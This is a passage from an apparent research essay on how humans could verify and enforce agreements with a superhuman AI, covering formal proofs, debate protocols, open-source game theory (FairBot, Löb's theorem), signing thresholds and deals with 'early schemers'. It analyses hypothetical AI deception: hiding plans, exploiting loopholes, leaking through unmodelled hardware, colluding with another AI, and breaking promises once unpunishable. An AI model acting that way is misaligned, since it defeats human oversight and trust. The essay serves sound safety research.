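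This method gives the right answer about C if at least one system is honest. Ran Canetti and others studied a similar arrangement in 2013 for people who hand calculations to servers they don't trust. The human side would need a second system with enough computing power to run A and no reason to lie in A's favour, so a copy of A would be a poor choice.

### Debates with a weaker judge

Some disputes about the clause can't be settled by checking a single step of a program. People may have to judge, for example, whether A's advice to a technician amounts to asking for a copy. Geoffrey Irving and others proposed AI debate for such questions in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and break the question into simpler ones until they reach one that a person can judge.

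A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a false claim into many subclaims that are too hard to check. The opponent may know that one of them is false but be unable to find it. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different tasks:

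1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until a person can judge the answer.

Bob can now give low probabilities to many subclaims instead of having to find the false one, and Alice then has to show where he is wrong. If neither can locate an error, Bob wins.

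This makes some correct arguments fail. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs all 100 of her subclaims to be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 0.99. Each figure looks reasonable, but if no two subclaims could fail together, the chances of failure would add up to 1 and the conclusion would have a probability of 0. If the conclusion instead needs only 60 of the 100, it fails only when at least 41 subclaims are false. One is false on average, so the probability of 41 or more is at most 1/41, or about 2.4%, however the subclaims are related. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in the separate probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

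They proved that an honest Alice can always win if she has a stable way of breaking up the question into subclaims she can settle. They also proved that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to a dishonest Alice's can win against her on average, even if her argument is unstable. Instability can therefore make the judge reject a true claim, but it doesn't help Alice win with a false one. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original theorem, which had defined stability with conditional probabilities.

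The results depend on several assumptions. Both true and false answers must have proofs that a program can check with the help of human judgements, and those judgements must be correct. The debate must be zero-sum. Alice's strategy must also be fixed before Bob's, because Bob learns his estimates by repeatedly simulating her side of the debate.

For the treaty, A would play Alice, and Bob would need to be another AI system with computing power close to A's. If Bob also stood to gain from the treaty, he might not oppose A at all. The guarantee for Bob also holds only on average over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the method to provide feedback during AI training, where an occasional wrong verdict matters less. A negotiator who holds one debate about C can't rely on that average, particularly if A can save its best false argument for that debate.

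In experiments, debate between language models has somewhat improved the accuracy of language-model judges on standard test questions. Those tests don't show how a judge would fare against an agent as far ahead of it as A.

### What a proof about the program doesn't cover

Even a flawless proof of C is only about a program, an input and a formal version of the clause. The example has so far assumed that all three match reality, but a government that relied on the proof would have to check that each one does.

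The hardware may do things that the proof's description of it leaves out. Soares and Fallenstein recount an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), in which an evolutionary search program was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The circuit it evolved instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would have ruled out this solution. Similarly, a proof that A never sends its files to the network port wouldn't cover a signal that leaves through the power supply. Fallenstein and Soares consider formal logic a natural tool for reasoning about source code but a poor one for reasoning about the physical environment.

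The input is easier to deal with. C covers only one exact description of the situation, so the proof may no longer apply if a single temperature reading differs on the day. The human side can ask A to prove that it keeps the clause for every input within stated limits. This will probably require a different proof, and inspectors would still have to check that the real situation was within those limits.

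The wording may be the hardest to check, because inspecting A's computers can't reveal what the negotiators forgot to write. Soares and Fallenstein argue that people's intentions, even for simple tasks, are too vague and too dependent on context to write out in full in machine-readable form. If the clause banned only copies, A could validly prove that it will comply and still use the loophole from section 2, a new program that does the same work.

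These doubts limit the confidence a proof can justify. Suppose the human side estimates a 1% chance that the computers aren't faithfully running the published code, a 2% chance that the real input falls outside the limits, and a 5% chance that A's action will satisfy the formal clause but defeat its purpose. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most 8%, so the proof supports a probability of at least 92% that A will do what the human side wanted. A longer or more careful proof of the same statement won't raise that probability.

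## Agreements between programs that can read each other

A proof of C would reassure the human side, but A may want reassurance too. Suppose the treaty gives A computing time in return for keeping the clause. A must forecast whether the human side will provide it, and each side's decision may depend on its forecast of the other's. Game theorists have studied this problem for programs that can read each other's code before acting.

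### The Prisoner's Dilemma with open code

Let H be a program that decides for the human side. H cooperates by releasing the computing time and defects by withholding it. A cooperates by keeping the clause and defects by breaking it. Each acts once, without seeing the other's move. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses payoffs that suit this example:

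| | A cooperates | A defects |
|---|---|---|
| H cooperates | 2 for each | 0 for H, 3 for A |
| H defects | 3 for H, 0 for A | 1 for each |

This is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting gets a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who know nothing about each other's reasoning therefore both defect and get 1, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

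In a program game, each side submits a program that takes the other's code as input and outputs a move. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither side could do better by submitting a different one. Defecting is no longer automatically best, because changing one program can change what the other does.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one side switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the side that switched gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. But if one side adds a comment to its code or translates it into another programming language, both defect. A and the human side could still use CliqueBot, however unequal they are, if they agreed on a text and both submitted it, and if that text really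 controls what each of them does.

### Cooperating after a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that bases its choice on how the other program will act rather than on how the other program's code is written. FairBot searches for a proof, from the axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

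No program can exploit FairBot if the axioms FairBot uses prove only true statements, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate. A's greater intelligence doesn't help, because no amount of computing can prove a false statement from such axioms.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is harder to see, because each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, which suggests that both searches would fail. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots do, none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Suppose A and H both follow FairBot's rule, perhaps in different code. Let U be the statement "A cooperates with H" and V the statement "H cooperates with A".

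1. The axioms prove that if U has a proof, V is true, because H would find the proof and cooperate.
2. For the same reason, they prove that if V has a proof, U is true.
3. A proof of "U and V" yields a proof of each part. So the axioms prove that if "U and V" has a proof, then "U and V" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, described in section 7, the axioms therefore prove "U and V".
5. Both searches find the proofs they need, and both programs cooperate.

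This agreement is possible because of the theorem from section 7 that kept an agent from trusting its successor's proofs. The two programs don't need the same code, and Barasz and colleagues show that they don't even need the same axioms, as long as both sets of axioms are strong enough for this argument.

The result depends on FairBot looking for a proof of cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot's rule, "cooperate unless proof of defection", sounds more generous than FairBot's. In the paper's proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns FairBot into CupodBot, so the proof that two FairBots cooperate becomes a proof that two CupodBots defect.

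The same trick settled an open problem about how FairBot and CupodBot play against each other. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will too, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing. A government that gave A the benefit of the doubt until it could prove A's intentions were bad would be in CupodBot's position.

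### Running the other program

H could also run A's code to see what A does. But if A decides by running H, the two programs simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. If both sides use this program with ε = 0.05, a chain of simulations averages 20 runs, and only about 0.6% of chains exceed 100. The last run in the chain cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both sides always cooperate.

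Suppose A instead submits a program that cooperates with probability q. H then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and A's average payoff is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

When ε is below one half, A's expected payoff is highest at q = 1, where A always cooperates. Unlike FairBot, H can lose a little against an A that always defects, because H cooperates 5% of the time and gets 0.95 on average instead of 1.

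Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that simulation works on programs that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, where it may be impossible to prove anything useful. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a simulating program and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium.

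An agreement among more than two programs needs a different design. If each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, every run starts 1.9 new runs on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates the others with a shortened list, so each layer of simulation has fewer layers below it. This lets the programs sustain any achievable outcome that gives each program more than the others could limit it to. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't reach all the outcomes possible in program games.

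Simulation doesn't help if H lacks the computing resources to run A. Like the trials in section 6, it also works only if A can't tell the simulation from the real decision.

### Cooperating on a price

If H can neither find a proof nor run A, it could use a logical inductor to assign a probability to the sentence "A cooperates", as Levine suggests, and cooperate when that probability is above some threshold, such as 0.9.

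Suppose both sides follow this rule on a long series of requests and use the same market. Both cooperate if the prices are near 1 and defect if they are near 0, so the prices are right in either case. No trader can then profit, and the market can settle on cooperation or on defection. In section 6, by contrast, no fixed price was correct because A defied the forecast.

For FairBot, Löb's theorem determines which of the two outcomes occurs, but the theorem's proof doesn't carry over to probabilities. The proof repeatedly combines a belief in S with a belief in "S implies T" to get a belief in T. If the first two each have probability 0.9, T may have a probability of only 0.8, and further steps can lower it again. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* says that moving from proofs to logical inductors eased the problem of self-trust but also removed the argument for cooperation.

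That post considers a replacement called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. Two NicerBots raise each other's probability of cooperating to 1, but the pair isn't an equilibrium. If H cooperates with a probability 0.05 above its forecast, A can reduce its cooperation to 95% of the time and H will still always cooperate. A then gets 2.05 on average, and H gets 1.9.

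Another candidate uses a simpler theorem, Payor's lemma. Let E be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let R be the statement "if E has a proof, then E is true". Each program cooperates if it can prove R. E trivially implies R, so a proof of E would yield a proof of R, which would make both programs cooperate. This reasoning proves R, so both programs cooperate. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* counts about 6 lines of logic for this argument, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

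Payor's lemma may still hold when beliefs are probabilistic, because it needs only a weaker rule, that someone who believes S also believes whatever provably follows from S. The rule works for probabilities because anything that provably follows from S is at least as probable as S. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* gives a proof like this but warns that its axioms for probability may not be good ones. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* extends the idea to groups whose members each have their own threshold for belief, though its author later called the framing somewhat confused. The encyclopedia entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version as something that might work.

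Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, have firmer results for a different kind of inductive player. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also consults many hypotheses, which are fast programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

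- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and in these tests the rewards fall further and further short of the promises.

For example, suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 0.6 and the value of a remote binary digit of π, with a different digit each time. It learns to take the 0.6, because a hypothesis that recommends the 0.6 always earns the reward it predicts, and one that predicts more than 0.6 from the digits keeps failing its tests. An agent can meet both conditions by auctioning each decision among the hypotheses and limiting each one's bid by the wealth it has earned.

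Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. Suppose the agents, A and H, usually cooperate, and A considers a hypothesis that defecting will earn it a reward of 2.5. If H also defects whenever A tests this hypothesis, A gets only 1 each time and learns to reject it. By contrast, learning methods that minimise regret always end in mutual defection in this game.

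Cooperation is possible for these agents but not guaranteed. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that they can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each side more than it can guarantee itself, which in this game is 1. In one such pattern, H always cooperates and A defects in 45% of rounds, so H averages 1.1 and A averages 2.45. An H that learned in this way could therefore keep supplying computing time to an A that broke the clause almost half the time. The theorem covers only long-run play, not either side's move in a single treaty.

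Oesterheld and colleagues explain why H can't use the more direct decision rule of choosing the action with the best expected result according to a logical inductor. H would need to know what would follow from an action it isn't going to take, and as section 3 noted, a logical inductor's conditional probabilities needn't make sense for such actions. Occasional random actions would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require them.

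### How long the proofs have to be

The original FairBot may search forever. Critch's version, FairBot_k, looks only for proofs of at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. Critch proved that two copies cooperate whenever k is above some threshold. The proof that FairBot_k needs to find has to include the number k, but writing k in binary takes only about log₂ k digits. For k = 10^100, that is 333 digits. The proof's length therefore grows much more slowly than k, so the proof fits within the k-symbol limit once k is large enough.

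For this to work, whenever a statement has a proof of k symbols, there must be a reasonably short proof of that fact from the same axioms. Critch expected the length of this second proof to be roughly proportional to k in practical systems. The argument also uses the fact that some lengths eventually stay below others, and assumes that this can be proved from the axioms. In September 2026, Levine listed this step, called internal domination, as one still to be established for a specific proof system.

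Duclaux and colleagues have since proved the bounded theorem for one concrete system without assuming either point. The proof assistant Lean checked the result, which is part of about 159,000 lines of code, most of them written by AI agents. Their bound on the work needed to verify a proof grows as the 16th power of the proof's length, which is enough because the argument involves verifying only very short proofs. They show that a threshold exists but don't calculate it.

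If the proof of cooperation took (log₂ k)^16 symbols, it would fit within a budget of k symbols only when k exceeded about 3 × 10³². If it took 100 × log₂ k symbols, a budget of about 1,000 would be enough. Levine therefore asks how much longer the proof of a statement S can be than the proof that if S is provable, then S is true. The two sides could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to work out how large a budget to plan for.

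Trying every possible proof is infeasible even when the budget is small. With an alphabet of only ten symbols, there are 10^50 strings of 50 symbols. A practical H would need a clever search method, or someone else would have to find the proof for H to check.

Agreements that depend on a failed search are especially hard to verify. Suppose a program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect, and it cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false, so the search fails and the program defects. The statement "this program defects" is therefore true, but any proof of it must be longer than the program's own search limit of k symbols.

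Nobody knows how much longer a proof of failure has to be in general. The answer is closely related to how long a proof must be to show that no proof of up to m symbols leads to a contradiction. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) reviews the known limits. Such a proof needs at least m^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0, and some polynomial in m is enough. Nobody knows whether about m symbols would be enough, and several results in the Lean project depend on the answer.

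Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to improve on FairBot, which cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot when there is no limit on proof length. FairBot defects against a program that always defects only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, so PrudentBot has to prove that the search fails. If PrudentBot and FairBot have the same finite limit on proof length, they cooperate if a short enough proof of that failure exists, and otherwise both defect.

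### When one program is much stronger

A can find far longer proofs than H can, but Critch proved that this needn't prevent cooperation. Suppose two different programs each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will. They then cooperate even if their limits on proof length are unequal, as long as both limits are above a threshold that depends on the pair. For example, if the threshold is 10⁶ symbols, an H with a limit of 10⁹ and an A with a limit of 10³⁰ cooperate.

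If H's budget is too small to find the proof, H defects. A FairBot-like A also defects, because it can't prove the false statement that H cooperates. A's extra power doesn't make up for H's small budget. The two fail to reach an agreement, but A doesn't exploit H.

Critch gives each program an extra allowance that depends on the length of the other's code. Even under favourable assumptions, this allowance has to grow slightly faster than that length. If A's code is a neural network with a trillion learned numbers, H would need an allowance of more than a trillion symbols. If A were a 10,000-character program, the allowance H needs would be at least a hundred million times smaller.

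A can therefore do most of what is needed to make itself verifiable. It can hand the decision about the clause to a short program that H can read. That program should base its cooperation on finding a proof that H will cooperate, rather than on failing to find something else. A can then use its computing power to find the proof that H needs and send it to H to check. The human side still has to confirm that the short program controls A's behaviour, which raises the doubts about hardware and wording described in section 7.

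If A makes none of these arrangements, it may be willing to cooperate even though no proof of this is short enough for H. H will then turn down a good agreement. H could avoid this by cooperating unconditionally, but A can easily prove that a simple H does this, and a PrudentBot with A's resources would then take the computing time and break the clause.

### A party without source code

So far H has been a program, but a real government consists of people, offices and laws, and nobody can derive its next decision from its constitution. This breaks the first step of the FairBot argument, which requires a proof from the axioms that H will cooperate if A's cooperation is provable. A minister can promise that the government will do this, but a promise doesn't supply the proof. A also has no government code to run, although it can still forecast the government's behaviour from its record.

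A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change its move without changing anything the other side observes beforehand. A government that could sign the treaty, pass the necessary laws and still withhold the computing time would be such a player. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, in any equilibrium where neither side picks its program at random, a player with undetectable deviations must play its best reply in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means defecting. A then does better by defecting too, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this kind, even if A is completely transparent.

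The government can escape this result without revealing everything. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated games with eight simple programs, each of which received partial information about its opponent. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. With a threshold of 80%, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. With a threshold of 100%, it became an equilibrium only when the information was complete. However, the programs had a list of the eight possible opponents, and A has no such list of the ways a government might behave.

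The human side could hand its decision to a real program that controls the release of computing time, and let A read the code. The FairBot argument would then apply again, but only if officials can't override the program unnoticed, for instance by cutting the power. A more capable AI system could negotiate for the human side instead, but two systems that can read each other's code may cooperate against the people they represent. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation to model such collusion in their experiments.

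People who can't read each other's minds rely on costlier devices, such as the contracts, treaties and audits Levine mentions. These can work by changing the payoffs. Suppose each side places a deposit worth two units with a third party and forfeits it by defecting. Against a cooperator, defecting then yields 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − 2 = −1, while cooperating yields 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other side does, and neither side has to read any code. But A would have to trust the third party, which would need to be able to detect a breach and still be able to penalise A afterwards.

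## Deciding whether a forecast is good enough to sign an agreement

The deposits described in section 8 protect both sides only if they have a third party they trust. Without one, the human side has to decide whether to sign based on the probability it assigns to C. How high that probability must be depends on how much the human side would gain from the treaty and lose from a breach. The forecast also affects A, which has a reason to keep the clause only if the human side would be less likely to sign with an A that was going to break it.

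### The probability at which signing pays

Let G be what the human side gains from signing if A keeps the clause, and L what it loses if A breaks it, both compared with refusing to sign. If p is the probability of C, signing gains

pG − (1 − p)L

on average, which is above zero when

p > L / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 90, the human side should sign if p is above 0.9. With L = 990, p has to be above 0.99. The chance of compliance divided by the chance of a breach has to exceed L/G, so a loss 11 times as large requires odds 11 times as good (99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1).

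*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives buying a used car as an everyday version of the problem. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. The buyer gains $2,000 if the car works and loses $8,000 if it doesn't, so they should buy it only if it is more than 80% likely to work.

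The human side may also lose by refusing. Suppose it would lose 50 because a reckless developer would then release a worse system. Signing still leads to a gain of 10 if A complies and a loss of 90 if it doesn't. Relative to refusing, the gain G is now 60 and the loss L is 40, so the threshold drops to 0.4.

### Losses that can't be recovered

Averages are a good guide when the human side signs many small agreements and can offset a loss on one with gains on the others. But a breach that put A beyond anyone's control would also end all later agreements. If those are worth W, the true loss is L + W. With G = 10, L = 90 and W = 900, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Small risks of such a loss also add up over many agreements, as they did over many requests in section 5.

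These are reasons to seek a better forecast before signing. Suppose p is 0.9 and L is 90, so signing today is worth nothing on average. Another year of study has an 80% chance of raising p to 1 and a 20% chance of lowering it to 0.5. The human side would then sign only in the first case, for an average gain of 0.8 × 10 = 8. It should wait if it would lose less than 8 by delaying.

Waiting can also make an agreement impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. For example, A and the human side might each have an even chance of ending up with most of the world's computing power. Both might now want to agree that the winner will leave the loser a tenth of it. Once one side has won, it has nothing to gain from making that promise. However, such a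 deal depends on the winner keeping its word when nobody can force it to.

### Doubt about the probability itself

A forecaster may say 0.999 and still be using a bad method. Suppose the human side thinks there is a 5% chance that the method doesn't work on A at all, in which case C is no better than a coin toss. Its own probability should then be

0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.974.

That is enough to sign when L is 90 but not when L is 990. Even if the forecaster were certain of C, the human side's probability would be only 0.975. To get above 0.99, the human side would have to reduce its doubt about the method below 2%.

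The same limit applies to a formal proof. In section 7, a flawless proof supported a probability of 92%, which meets a threshold of 90% but not 99%. To raise that probability, the human side should spend its remaining time inspecting the computers and rewriting the clause.

For a single decision with fixed gains and losses, only the average probability matters. An average of 0.9 leads to the same decision whether every forecast in the range is close to 0.9 or there is a 90% chance that A is completely reliable and a 10% chance that it always cheats. The distinction matters if the human side can try a small agreement first, because the trial would expose A if it always cheats but probably not if it breaks one agreement in ten at random.

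### When the forecast gives the agent a reason to comply

Suppose A gains g if the human side signs, and keeping the clause costs A an amount c. Let k be the probability that the human side signs if A is going to keep the clause, and b the probability that it signs if A is going to break it. An A that will keep the clause expects k(g − c), and an A that will break it expects bg. Keeping the clause is therefore better for A when

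(k − b)g > kc.

Dividing both sides by kg shows that A should be willing to give up any share of its benefit smaller than 1 − b/k.

Forecaster X from section 5 gives every agent 0.9, so the human side signs with everyone or with no one. That makes k equal to b, and an agent never gains by keeping the clause, even though X is perfectly calibrated. Forecaster Y gives 1.0 to 80 of the 90 agents that keep their word and to none of the ten that don't. If the human side signs only with those 80, k is 80/90, or 0.89, and b is 0, so an agent gains by keeping the clause whenever g exceeds c. If the human side also signed with two of the ten cheats, b would be 0.2, and an agent would gain by keeping the clause only if c were less than about 77% of g.

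A desperate human side can lose this advantage even with a good forecaster. If it would lose 50 by refusing, its threshold is 0.4, so it will also sign with the 20 agents to which Y gives 0.5. Every agent then gets a treaty, k and b are both 1, and no agent has a reason to comply. To keep the advantage, the human side would have to commit in advance to refusing those 20 agents, even though signing would look better when it came time to decide.

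A's position is like the traveller's in Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. The traveller is stranded in a desert without cash and promises to pay a passing driver for a ride to town once they arrive. The driver is good at reading people and will help only someone who is going to pay. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but the driver will leave behind any traveller who would refuse to pay for that reason.

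The driver doesn't need to be an especially good judge. If the driver reads people correctly 60% of the time, k is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so when the ride is worth more than three times the fare, it is better to be someone who pays. But this comparison of two kinds of traveller doesn't show that a traveller who has already arrived will pay. After the signing, A can likewise save c by breaking the clause. It will keep the clause if it has bound itself in advance or values keeping promises. It may also keep the clause because it follows a decision theory on which it should act as it would have wanted the human side to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a theory of this kind, but they don't think it would make a superintelligence keep its promises to people.

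### Ten smaller agreements

The human side could divide the treaty into ten equal stages and stop after any breach. With G = 10 and L = 90, each stage offers a gain of 1 against a loss of 9. Considered alone, a stage has the same threshold as the whole treaty, 0.9, because the gain and the loss are both divided by ten. But the human side can lose only 9 from a breach, as long as the breach affects just that stage.

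How much this helps depends on when A would break the clause and on whether the possible loss builds up:

| How an A that cheats would do it | Human side's total result | Probability of full compliance needed to start |
|---|---|---|
| One treaty, broken | −90 | 0.90 |
| Ten stages, broken at the first | −9 | 0.47 |
| Ten stages, broken at the last, with a loss of 9 | 9 − 9 = 0 | Any above 0 |
| Ten stages, broken at the last, with a loss of 90 | 9 − 90 = −81 | 0.89 |

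The last row applies if A can keep the computing power from each stage and use all of it in one breach. A would then have good reason to save its breach for the best moment, as in section 6, and dividing the treaty would lower the threshold by only about one percentage point. The benefit in the third row is available only if inspectors can take back the computing power from each stage before the next begins.

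A known final stage also weakens A's reason to comply. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes this problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma with exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the tenth round, so each player does best to defect then. If both players expect that, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Leaving the number of rounds uncertain can fix this. If there is always a 90% chance of another stage, and each stage is worth a net 2 units to A, the expected value of future stages is 18 units. A then has no reason to commit a breach worth less than 18 units, though it would still commit one worth 100.

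Yudkowsky and Soares add that a player can sometimes tell that the game is over. Their example is the European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. A might recognise that the game was over before the human side did.

### Why a superintelligence's promise might not bind it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. It asks them to let it grow into a superintelligence, and promises to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future that people would like. Once it has grown, nobody can punish it for breaking its word. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that it would care about promises for their own sake. Human honour evolved in small groups whose members dealt with each other repeatedly, and training an AI is a very different process.

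Their objection is that even if an AI could bind itself, people couldn't distinguish it from one that was lying or mistaken about how it would later think. The AI might offer tools for reading its mind, but people would have to judge whether the tools worked. A weak AI might be wrong about them, and a strong one could design them to deceive. In the formula, b would equal k, so even an AI that would have kept a promise to a better judge would have no reason to keep one made to people. Two superintelligences that could read each other might still reach an agreement, as two FairBots do.

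Resolution across many agents doesn't fully answer this objection. Y's figures of 0.89 and 0 are averages over 100 agents, and Y may have recognised the ten cheats only because their code contained an obvious plan. If A could hide its plan, Y would give A 1.0 whether or not A was going to cheat. Soares stressed this in a 2022 essay. People may well be better than chance at telling good AI designs from bad ones, but it matters to a particular AI whether their decision about that AI depends on what it will later do.

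Asking for less makes the condition easier to meet. If keeping the promise would reduce A's benefit by only 1%, b only has to be slightly more than 1% lower than k. Soares considered a promise to leave people a single star system, roughly one part in 10²⁴ of everything the AI could reach. He guessed that a superintelligence could still become confident enough that the people who released it hadn't looked in the right place. That would take about as much evidence as correctly predicting 80 coin tosses. Soares didn't show that an agent could rule out its own errors to that degree, so this part of the argument is less secure than the claim that people can't read such an agent today.

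Soares also argued that people who could verify such a promise would not need to bargain. Anyone who understood a mind that well, and could describe a good future precisely enough to bargain for it, could build an AI that wanted that future anyway. This argument is persuasive when the promise is to give people a good future. A ban on copying requires much less, because people would need to understand only the part of A that decides about copies. But they would also need to know that this part would stay in control as A grew, and Soares's objection applies again to that requirement.

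*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* replies to Soares that an AI that has taken over might spare people because it suspects it is in a simulation whose makers would reward it for doing so. This wouldn't require anyone to have read the AI's mind, so the argument doesn't help with forecasting C.

### Deals with AI systems that probably can't take over

Most proposals for deals with AI concern weaker systems. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the basic argument that an AI that could attempt a takeover, but isn't sure it would succeed, might cooperate if people gave it the option. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, but they doubt that a deal would bind the more capable system the AI later becomes, much as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

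Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris developed the idea in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* in 2025. A schemer is an AI that hides its own goals while it waits for a chance to pursue them, and an early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining substantial control of the future. Such an AI might expect its developers to replace it with a stronger system that doesn't share its goals. People could pay it to reveal that it is misaligned, report security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research.

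How much people have to offer depends on the AI's chance of taking over. Suppose the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, has a chance w of taking everything, and would give up that chance by accepting a deal. People offer it a share s of future resources, and it assigns probability r to their both staying in control and handing over the share. It should accept if rs is greater than w. If w is 1% and r is 50%, any share above 2% is enough. If w rises to 60%, no offer is enough, because even a promise of everything gives the AI an expected share of only 50%. An AI that cares less about each additional unit of resources would accept a smaller share.

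People and the early AI can both gain from an agreement because a later AI is a rival to both. Suppose people have a 50% chance of keeping control, the early AI has a 1% chance of taking it and the later AI has a 49% chance. With the early AI's help, people's chance rises to 80%. If people promise it 5% of the resources they control, it can expect 4% of all resources instead of 1%, and people can expect 76% instead of 50%.

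The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The trustees would hold most of it until people had better tools for investigating what the AI had done. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in which an AI agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People pay it later if they can verify that it complied and that it will spend the money acceptably.

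Paying afterwards changes A's calculation. Let k now be the probability that investigators approve the payment if A kept the clause, and b the probability that they do so if A broke it. A has to bear the cost c before it knows whether people will pay, so complying is better when

r(k − b)g > c.

If r is 0.5, k is 0.95 and b is 0.15, the promised payment has to be worth at least 2.5 times what A gives up. People no longer have to forecast A's decision to decide whether to pay, because they can look at what A did. But they still need to be able to withhold the payment. They can safely buy a report of a security flaw this way, because they can check it immediately. A promise not to attempt a takeover is different, because a successful takeover would leave nobody able to investigate.

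*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later reply, relies on this distinction. It supports some deals but expects less from promises not to take over. One copy of an AI can provide evidence of misalignment in a single conversation, but a promise not to take over requires nearly every copy to behave well in every high-stakes situation for a long time. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 99.9% chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be only 37%. A no-takeover deal also requires the AI to know enough about current research to believe people's offer, yet still think they might catch it cheating.

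The same article raises two difficulties on the human side. A company may not have the authority to promise future resources on behalf of a government, let alone humanity. And if AI abilities jump suddenly, developers may go straight from a system they can control without a deal to one that doesn't need a deal.

### Making human promises believable

An AI that receives an offer also has to consider whether the offer is real. Developers often test models in invented situations, and could invent a deal to see how a model responds. If 99 of every 100 offers were tests with no payment, the AI should value an offer at about a hundredth of what it promises.

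In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies stop inventing situations that resemble real deals. A company could also choose a string of text, promise never to lie to a model in any conversation that contains it, and prevent outsiders from using it. Finally, it could promise to compensate an AI that had harmed its own interests by helping people, especially if they had deceived it. The company would save the AI and its records so that investigators could later work out what it was owed.

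These measures would raise r, the AI's estimate of the chance that people will pay. They wouldn't help people predict what the AI will do, and a fully believable offer would still fail if the AI could gain more by breaking the agreement.

### Trade and legal rights

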